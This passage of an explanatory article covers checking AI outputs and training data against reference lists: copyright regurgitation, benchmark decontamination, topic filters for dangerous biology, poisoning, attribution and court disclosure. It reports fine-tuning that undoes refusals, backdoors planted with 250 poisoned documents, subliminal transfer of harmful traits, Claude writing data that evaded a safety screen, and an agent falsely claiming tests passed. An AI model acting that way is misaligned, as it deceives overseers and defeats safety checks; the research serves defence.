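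Only Gemini showed clear signs of a look-up that recognises copied text. GPT-4.1's refusals look more like trained behaviour, because it sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. Grok refused once, partway through *1984*. Claude's refusals depended partly on the length of the responses, which either a look-up or training could explain.

A passage of thousands of words is the easiest copying to detect. Any of the exact methods described earlier would have flagged it if the book had been in the reference set. The companies either had no such check on these books or had one that failed. Anthropic's guardrails for the songs in the publishers' lawsuit would not have covered a novel. Newer models have since replaced all four models, so the results describe the services as they were in 2025.

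Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (trained them further on new examples) to turn plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of other books. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, even when the fine-tuning examples came only from the novels of a different author, Haruki Murakami.

That percentage combines 100 attempts at each excerpt and counts runs of as few as five words, which also occur in original writing. In the tests on other authors' books, only 5.6% of the words counted belonged to runs of more than 50 words. But the longest runs exceeded 460 words, and GPT-4o's runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books tested.

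Fine-tuning had undone the training that kept the model from reciting. Gemini's separate filter still worked, and often returned an empty response with the book's title and the position of the match. But it also missed a lot. It blocked some responses that matched *Sapiens*, a popular history, yet long matching passages in Gemini's output still covered 42% of the book.

Output filters have another limit. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own machines, so DeepSeek cannot make them use a filter.

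### Does a filter help or hurt in court?

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to appropriate and proportionate technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. The code does not require a particular method, so a company could rely on training its model to refuse requests for such content.

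In the United States, developers have an indirect legal reason to check outputs. Two courts ruled in 2025 that training on books could be fair use, and in both cases the authors who sued had no good evidence that the models reproduced their work. The U.S. Copyright Office also counts effective limits on output in the developer's favour. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, compare this with the lawsuits over Google's scanned books, in which the courts considered how well the copies were secured. They argue that if a defence depends on security, the developer may have to improve its safeguards as people find new ways around them.

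Even a good output filter may not prevent copyright infringement everywhere. In a case brought by GEMA, a German collecting society, a court found that OpenAI's model had memorized song lyrics. As Ahmed and colleagues describe the ruling, both the lyrics memorized inside the model and any lyrics it outputs can be infringing copies. Blocking the outputs would leave the copies inside the model. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

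A filter shows that a company thinks copying is possible, and Gemini's filter also stops answers that repeat a user's own documents. Installing one therefore doesn't amount to an implicit admission that the model produces infringing copies, as *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* claims. If courts accepted filters as evidence against the companies that install them, as some critics argue they are, companies would have a reason to leave their models unfiltered.

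Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that run Gemini, because Gemini's filter can name a book and the position of a match. *Once more, with feeling*, an article in the writers' newsletter The Freelance, adds that keeping such copies could be very bad for Google in court.

Someone needs a copy of a book to compute its fingerprints, but can delete the copy afterwards. A plain Bloom filter couldn't identify which book an output matches. A table of 128-bit hashes could if it stored a title and position with each hash, and the company wouldn't need the text to confirm the matches. A suffix array does need the text, and anyone who holds an FM-index can reconstruct the text from it. A company worried about keeping copies could therefore choose hashes, though they need more storage and allow less flexible searches.

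Google may also have copies that it is allowed to keep. A US appeals court ruled in its favour over its scanned books in 2015. That ruling does not settle whether Google may use the scans to check a chatbot's outputs, or what the law allows in other countries.

### Outputs with nothing to match

Someone overseeing an AI system might want to detect more than copying. Suppose a coding agent reports "All tests passed" without having run any. A search would find the same sentence in many honest reports, but those matches wouldn't show that this report was false. To detect the lie, the overseer has to look at what the agent did.

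Harmful advice can be just as hard to find by matching. If a chatbot copies instructions for making a poison from a known manual, a search of an index that contains the manual will find the match. But if the chatbot explains the same steps in its own words, the two texts may share no string long enough to notice. A search by meaning could still find the manual, but no search can find a source for advice that nobody has written down before.

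A monitor for such outputs has to judge their content, usually with another language model. In tests by Meeus and colleagues on pairs of code samples, the best judge wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs that did not match. At the traffic assumed here, a monitor with the same error rate would flag about 30 million harmless responses a day, and there would be no exact index to check them against.

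## Screening training data against reference lists

The main difficulty in screening training data is knowing what to look for. A published test provides a complete list of its questions, but no complete list exists of the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Some harmful training data also doesn't resemble anything people would think to list.

### Test questions in web crawls

Decontamination keeps benchmarks, the question sets developers use to test models, out of the training data. Otherwise a model may recite the answers instead of working them out. Decontamination is the easiest kind of screening because the list is short and the developer has the full text of every entry.

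The developers of infini-gram mini used their index to look for 24 benchmarks in public corpora and recent web crawls. They scored each question in three steps:

1. A program takes every 50-character string in the question that begins at the start of a word.
2. It looks up each string in the corpus.
3. It divides the number of strings it found by the total.

They called a question "dirty" if the score was 80% or more, "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%, and "clean" if it was lower.

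The bridge sentence has 77 characters and contains five such strings. If the corpus includes the sentence unchanged, the score is 100%. If the corpus has only the version with "inspectors" in place of "engineers", the score is zero, because all five strings include the changed word. Changing one word affects the score less in longer questions. At about six characters per word, including the space, a changed word in the middle of a question alters about nine strings, so a question of more than about 50 words would still count as dirty.

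The table shows the percentage of dirty questions in four collections, according to the team's online *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*.

| Benchmark | Subject | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | May 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
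| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.8 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 74.2% for GSM8K comes from the May crawl alone. In the seven other collections the team checked, the figure was never above 7.3%. A single upload can cause such a jump. Most of the dirty GSM8K questions in the January crawl came from one dataset built from GSM8K, with deliberate mistakes in the solutions to test whether models could spot them. MGSM, a benchmark that reuses 250 GSM8K questions, also rose in the May crawl, to 72.8%, so a similar upload is probably the cause.

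For reading tests such as SQuAD, the team searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a match may show only that the corpus includes the Wikipedia article.

Some dirty questions appear without their answers. The team used a language model to sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark. In the January crawl, 58% did, and another 30.2% appeared without any answer. Between 1% and 3% of the matches were false, typically for very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

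The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because an exact search misses some reworded questions, as SoftMatcha 2 showed on another corpus.

How much a leak inflates a model's score depends on how much other data the model is trained on. *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* describes experiments with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With the usual amount of training data for a model's size, even a small leak raised the scores. With much more data, the models could forget questions that had appeared 144 times in training. A developer can't count on such forgetting for leaks near the end of training, because little training data remains.

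### A check with random rewards

Ettinger and colleagues built a new decontamination tool for Olmo 3 and used it on the model's midtraining data, the 100 billion tokens of selected text that follow the main training on web pages. In a set of experiments called RL-Zero, the model practises on problems straight after midtraining. The team removed any of these problems that overlapped with the earlier training data.

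They also had a way to test whether the removal had worked. In this kind of practice, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens the attempts that earn a reward, normally given for a correct answer. If the rewards are random, the model learns nothing about which answers are correct, so its scores should not improve.

Other researchers had found that training with random rewards raised some models' scores as much as training with real ones. Ettinger and colleagues point to leaked test questions as a cause. A model that has already memorized the answers may need only some further training, even with uninformative rewards, to start producing them. Olmo 3's scores did not improve when the team trained it with random rewards.

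This is good evidence against a large leak of the test questions, and it is useful because it doesn't depend on the search it checks. It is weaker evidence against small leaks, and it can't rule out training examples that merely resemble the test. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of most CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data, and a tool that compares wording would not remove those duplicates.

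Some of the resemblance is deliberate. For midtraining, the Olmo 3 team generated 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 examples in the training half of MATH, another mathematics benchmark. In a trial, training on these problems and their worked solutions raised the model's score on the test half by 13.2 points. MATH's designers published the training half for this purpose, and the new problems need not match any test question. If none match, the overlap score would be zero both for a model trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems and for one that was not, despite their different preparation.

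### The cost of reading everything

The Olmo 3 team ran rule-based filters and small classifiers over its 252.6 billion web documents for $11,300, or 4.5 cents per million documents. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per hour for each graphics chip. Filtering all the documents therefore cost about 0.4% as much as training.

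The team used these filters to select good English text, not to find listed items. But most of the work in such a pass is fetching and decoding the documents, and looking up a few hashes or strings for each one would add little. The lists are also small, like those LAION used to clean its image dataset. A developer that already filters its whole corpus could therefore check it against a list at very little extra cost.

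### Keywords, then a classifier

To keep dangerous knowledge out of training data, developers remove documents by topic, because no reference list of such documents exists. A developer may want to keep a model from learning how to make biological weapons, but nobody can name every document that would help, and a new document can explain the same facts in other words.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They worked with a harmless stand-in, facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are related to dangerous biology but not dangerous themselves. Their filter has two stages:

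1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted these terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the corpus without further checks.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates the probability that each one contains sensitive material. It reads long documents in pieces, and the program removes a document if any piece scores above a threshold.

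The first stage is an exact search against a list of words rather than documents. It cleared 91.58% of the main training documents, so the slower classifier had to process only the remaining 8.42%.

In tests, the keyword search caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. That share must be lower for ordinary web pages, because very few of them are sensitive, while more than a third of the test documents were. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version that removed only documents with a classifier score above 0.5. It removed 0.94% of the main training documents, about one in nine of those the keywords had flagged.

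For their main experiments, they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They set the threshold at about 0.01, so the program removed a document even if the classifier gave it only a 1% chance of being a problem. This removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

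| Filter | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Guessing would score 25% on either test of sensitive biology. When the models were not shown the options, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the four answers, the filtered models did little better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill. In the original version of this benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues discarded 405 questions that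 three other models could answer without the question.

General ability hardly changed. The two higher averages are due largely to one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

### What ignorance protects against

Filtering training data is especially useful for models that anyone can download, because users can bypass output filters and train the model further to undo its refusals. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this further training. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the sensitive topics.

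O'Brien and colleagues do not consider this a large amount of computing for a determined attacker. They think good training text would be harder to obtain, since the research dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filter doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, the models trained on the filtered data answered well. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself, although a person could read the same pages without the model.

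Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Two other research groups removed toxic or harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, but learns precise scientific facts from a few documents that a filter can remove. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

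### One percent of the computation

According to O'Brien and colleagues, building and running the full filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. About two-thirds of those operations came from using larger language models to write and label examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once.

The count of operations understates how much chip time filtering took. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. The keyword search doesn't need graphics chips, so they may have been idle for much of the run, and a better-organised run should use fewer chip-hours.

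At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5,800 for 500 million documents, or $11.50 per million, which is about 250 times the price of the Olmo 3 filters. At that rate, filtering all 252.6 billion of Olmo 3's original documents would cost $2.9 million, more than training the model. Running the filter after the quality filters and deduplication, when 9.7 billion documents remain, would cost about $110,000, or 4% of the training cost.

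### Anthropic's single classifier

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried several ways of removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before choosing one. The method that used the least compute searched for sensitive names from a list. The one that used the most asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the company's larger models, to judge each document against written rules. A third method used a much smaller language model, trained on labelled examples, and needed an amount of compute in between.

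Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so they had Claude write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small model scored 0.94. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged), and a perfect method scores 1. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model and tried adding a second method to it.

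Also flagging documents that contained the listed names did not consistently improve the filter, perhaps because the small model already caught most of them. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse. The model trained on the resulting data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had performed very well.

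Chen and colleagues settled on the small model alone as their filter. It reduced the trained model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). They call this a 33% reduction because the filter removed a third of the model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Scores for general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly.

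By the same measure, the filters in the EleutherAI study removed 42% to 50% of the lead on multiple-choice questions. The two results are hard to compare because the models and questions differ, and because O'Brien and colleagues were willing to discard many harmless documents. Both results suggest that a topic filter reduces what a model knows about a subject without hurting it much elsewhere. In both studies, multiple-choice scores stayed above the level of guessing.

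A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, used to limit what models learn about medicine. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filter set back learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry developers most are far larger than any in these experiments.

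### When 250 documents are enough

A topic filter can work even if it misses some documents. If one in 10,000 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents were about a dangerous subject, a filter that caught 98% of them would leave about 19,000 in the corpus, and the model might learn little from so few.

Screening for data poisoning leaves less room for error. An attacker plants documents in the training data to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Anyone can publish text on the web, so the feasibility of an attack depends mainly on how many documents it needs. Earlier studies expressed this number as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that attacks on large models would require an unrealistic amount of text.

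Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether a backdoor works. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

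Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the examples used to fine-tune a model. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments leave the size of the threat uncertain. Making a model produce gibberish is a simple goal, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training would survive the safety training that companies do afterwards, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

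The number of documents matters most for screening. In a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, 250 are one in 39 million. No classifier in this section has a miss rate anywhere near that low, and a reference list can't help until someone knows the trigger phrase.

### Data with nothing wrong in it

Unlike a poisoned document, the training data described in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains nothing that a reader could object to. The researchers gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a second model on the rest. The second model also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

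Comparing those numbers with a reference set could not reveal the trait, because numbers from a model that prefers owls look like any others. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern that affects only models closely related to the one that generated them.

A developer can therefore reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each piece of training data, without matching any content. These records would cover a lot of text, since Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of Olmo 3's midtraining data as synthetic. Models from other families, such as Qwen and Gemini, wrote much of this synthetic text. The owl experiments suggest that traits should rarely pass between models from different families. A company that trains a model on text written by another version of the same model has more reason for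 concern.

Screening can also fail against someone who sets out to defeat it. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers did not want. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

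The test favored the attacker because the model was small and the attacker could learn which documents the developer's filter rejected. Someone who plants text on the web doesn't normally have that information. But the result shows that training data can be unsafe even when every document in it looks harmless. It also gives developers a reason to keep the details of their screens private, which makes it harder for outside auditors to judge how good those screens are.

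### What a search can certify

If an exhaustive search finds no matches, a developer can state that the listed items are absent from the data, under the chosen definition of a match. An auditor with the same data, list and definition can repeat the search and must get the same result, which makes this claim easier to check than most others about a training corpus.

The claim "No GSM8K question has a score of 80% or more in our web data" is precise, but it could be true even if the web data contained a translated question or one with different numbers, or if the fine-tuning examples contained an exact copy. The developer therefore has to specify which version of the list it used, how it cleaned the text before comparing, where it set the threshold and which stages of training it searched.

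A classifier can support only an estimate, such as the keyword screen's 98% recall, not a claim that the target material is absent. The estimate holds only if the test documents resemble the corpus. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the test but worst in the actual filter, so test results can be badly misleading.

Reading a random sample is even less effective at finding rare items. To have a 95% chance of encountering at least one of 250 poisoned documents among 9.7 billion, an auditor would have to read about 116 million. At one document a minute, this would take one person nearly a thousand years of full-time work, and the auditor would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

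Once somebody discovers the trigger phrase, perhaps because a user reports strange behaviour, the phrase can go on the list. A full-text index can then find, in seconds, every document that contains it.

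## What a match proves about origin, and who can look

Suppose a chatbot writes the sentence about the closed bridge, and a search finds the same sentence in the model's training data. The match could support three claims about where the sentence came from, some better than others.

| Claim | What the match adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is in the corpus | Proof | Nothing, if the developer trained on the data in the index |
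| The model memorized it | A reason to suspect it | Evidence that the model produces it more readily than similar text it never saw |
| A particular document caused the output | One candidate, perhaps among many | An estimate of how the output would change without that document |

Which claim matters depends on the purpose. An author who objects to unlicensed training only has to show that the text was in the corpus. An author who argues that the model itself contains a copy has to show memorization. A scheme that paid authors by how much their work contributed would have to measure influence.

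Liu and colleagues warn users of OLMoTrace not to treat the documents it finds as causes of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is correct. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which traces how training data shaped a model, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support what the model wrote. A web page can confirm a fact that the model learned from a different page.

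### Memorized or merely predictable

A model may write a sentence from its training data simply because the sentence is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the researchers asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages included in the prompt. The model succeeded equally often with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 other passages, so its success is not evidence of memorization.

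The same mistake is harder to spot in research. In one published method, researchers search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation, and treat success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized because its training data ended long before then.

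Their remedy is a matched comparison:

1. Choose passages from the training data, and control passages of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles from after its training.
2. Give the model the text that precedes each passage, and calculate the probability that it continues with the passage itself.
3. For each training passage, count the controls with a probability at least as high. If there are m of them among N controls, compute p = (1 + m)/(N + 1).
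4. Claim memorization only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

With 99 controls, a passage that scores higher than all of them has p = 1/100. If the model had never seen the passage and the controls were well matched, the passage would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would come first 1% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 later ones. They gave the model 50 tokens of each article and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original.

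| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorization at 10 tokens was therefore just the model predicting ordinary text. The matching runs in OLMoTrace's tests averaged 10.4 tokens, so a typical run is too short to show memorization by itself. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

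This kind of contamination also makes corpus searches useful for memorization tests, because a researcher who can search the whole corpus can check that the controls don't appear in it, at least as exact strings.

### Most of a memorized book stays inside

Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. They paired each book from the training data with a later one by the same author. From the later book, they removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent Hunger Games novel, and noted the highest probability that any remaining passage reached. They counted a passage in the older book as memorized if its probability exceeded that maximum.

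The resulting thresholds were tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because even a good model rarely predicts 50 tokens of unfamiliar prose correctly. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Most of this text would never appear in practice. Someone would have to run the model about 3 × 10²¹ times to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand runs per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

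Courts may have to choose between the 12.3% and 68.5% figures for *The Da Vinci Code*. The German court in the GEMA case found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs at issue. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy inside a model only if extracting the work is straightforward. Under that test, courts would favour the 12.3% figure. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases.

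A matched comparison can support a claim of memorization but can't rule it out, because a different prompt might draw out a passage that the test didn't. Good controls also may not exist. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so researchers would have to compare the existing ones with other writers' mysteries.

### How many copies leave a trace

People who cannot search a model's training corpus sometimes try to infer its contents from the model, which researchers call membership inference. Training makes a model better at predicting its training text, so a sentence that it predicts unusually well may have been in the corpus.

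Most researchers testing the method have had to guess which sentences were in the model's training data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count exact copies of test sentences in the public training corpora of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The test sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six classic novels. Most of the comparison sentences differed from a real one by a single word, and a search of the index found none of them in the corpus.

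Nik Khah scored the method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training sentence above a random comparison sentence. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. With the smallest OLMo 2 model, the novel sentences scored 0.60. More copies did not raise the score. Sentences with 1 to 9 copies scored 0.66, and those with 100 to 999 scored 0.57. Twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83, but a famous line may be easy to predict for reasons other than the number of copies.

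Nik Khah ran the same sentences through models from both families to separate copying from other causes. The two corpora contain each sentence a different number of times, so the family trained on more copies of it should predict it better. Among sentences from the same novel, the effect was barely visible. On a scale where −1 would be a perfect relationship, the rank correlation was −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter models and slightly weaker for the larger pair.

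The one-word changes also gave a misleading detection result. The models found the original easier to predict than the altered version in more than 90% of pairs, but this preference was about as strong for sentences that occurred once as for those that occurred a hundred times, because the models were responding to the author's better choice of word.

These results come from short literary sentences and models with at most 13 billion parameters. In the largest of these models, the preference for the original began to increase with the number of copies once the famous lines were included. The Llama results suggest that larger models memorize more, so membership inference may work better on them. But for an article with only a few copies online, the model is a poor source of evidence, and someone has to search the corpus.

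### Influence functions

To estimate which documents caused an output, researchers use influence functions. These approximate how the output's probability would change if the model gave slightly more weight to one training document. The basic formula is

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ d,

where g and d are the gradients of the output and the document. A gradient is a list with one number per model parameter, which describes how changing that parameter would affect the model's prediction of the text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the document also makes the output more likely. H is a matrix that describes how the training error curves as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for parameters that have unusually large effects.

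Which study is largest depends on whether one counts parameters or training data. Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covered models with up to 52 billion parameters but searched only part of the corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched all 160 billion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) covered a 70-billion-parameter model but only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

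Chang and colleagues used their influence method to trace facts, such as the country where a college is located. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the right answer after one more training step on them. Many of those passages didn't state the fact, but mentioned the same names or described similar relationships between other things. The document that matches an answer is therefore often not the one that influenced it most, although the two kinds of evidence agreed more closely in larger models.

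Influence functions require far more computation than text matching. Computing a document's gradient takes roughly as much work as training on the document once, so building an index for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model could cost about as much as the $2.75 million training run. Storage is less of an obstacle. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, the gradients for their 365 million passages would take up 48 terabytes, compared with about 1.1 terabytes for an infini-gram index of the same text. Li and colleagues have since cut storage by up to a factor of 20 from an earlier method.

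The scores are also uncertain. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation on small models, warns that random differences between training runs can change the results. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the 10% of documents with the most influence on a model's toxic language, and toxicity fell by 10% at most. Suppressing individual influential tokens reduced toxicity much more. So a list of influential documents is a good place to start an investigation, but a weak basis for paying or blaming any one author.

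### When a search finds nothing

A count of exact matches gives a minimum number of copies. Both corpora certainly contained many copies of the novels, but Nik Khah found that a 140-word paragraph from one of them typically had no match because of small formatting differences. The study's OLMo 2 index also omitted the last stage of the model's pretraining, so it would miss any copies there.

A result of zero matches can also mean that the search failed. Nik Khah began each batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", from the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and discarded the batch if the index reported no matches for it.

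If an index covers a share f of the corpus and copies of a text are scattered at random, the index misses all n copies with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. An index of half the corpus would miss a text with one copy half the time, and a text with ten copies about one time in a thousand. Finding no match in a partial index is therefore fairly good evidence that a text was not widely copied in the corpus, but poor evidence that it was absent.

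A web search engine is an even weaker substitute for the corpus. It doesn't cover privately licensed books and archives, or pages that have disappeared since the developer collected them, so an output with no match on today's web may still be a copy.

### Open corpora and official summaries

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run these searches on the best-known models. With an open model such as OLMo 2, anyone can look up a sentence, count its copies and read the documents that contain them. Anyone who doubts the results can download the corpus and build a separate index, but they still have to assume that the developer trained on the data it published.

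Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace also makes it easier to find personal information, copyrighted text and toxic material in the training data.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In the template, developers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies may list fewer.

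A newspaper can learn from the list that its website was a major source, but not which articles the developer took. A blogger whose site is missing from the list learns almost nothing, because the template leaves out most domains. Site owners can compare the list with their own server records, which show visits from crawlers that identify themselves, but not with the corpus. Under the Act, regulators are not expected to check the data work by work either.

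### Inspection by court order

A lawsuit can force a developer to reveal more. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI scraped more than 10 million articles, nearly a third of them from the Times. Even a list this long is manageable, because an infini-gram index of 10.8 million articles, at 1,300 tokens each, would take up only about 100 gigabytes.

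OpenAI and the publishers suing it have fought for years over what OpenAI could search. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says OpenAI maintained that it had no way to search its training corpus, and that searching or producing its chat logs would be technically burdensome and threaten users' privacy. The publishers say an OpenAI engineer's testimony in April 2026 contradicted this. They say OpenAI had already searched the corpus for their journalism and assembled 78 million anonymized chats to study infringement before the Times sued. Soon after the lawsuit began, they say, it also used a Bloom filter to detect copied text in outputs.

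In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for concealing these tools and deleting chat logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

If the publishers' account is right, OpenAI had been doing what it called infeasible. Matching is fast in any case. At the Bloom filter speed from the previous estimates, one processor core could check 20 million responses of average length in about 13 hours. Removing personal details from private conversations is slower than matching and easier to get wrong, so the privacy objection was the more serious one.

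The publishers had asked for 120 million chats but accepted a sample of 20 million. They say OpenAI replaced millions of the chats in this sample, and that the first version it delivered was so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable.

In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats. If the sample was random, the true rate would be between 0.8 and 1.8 per million, allowing only for sampling error. If OpenAI replaced some of the chats, as the publishers allege, this range may not hold.

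The figure also depends on how long a copied passage had to be to count, which articles the expert compared, and whether OpenAI's filter had already blocked some copies. It excludes close paraphrases. Even a rate of one in a million would mean about 3,000 copies a day if it applied to the 3 billion daily responses assumed earlier.

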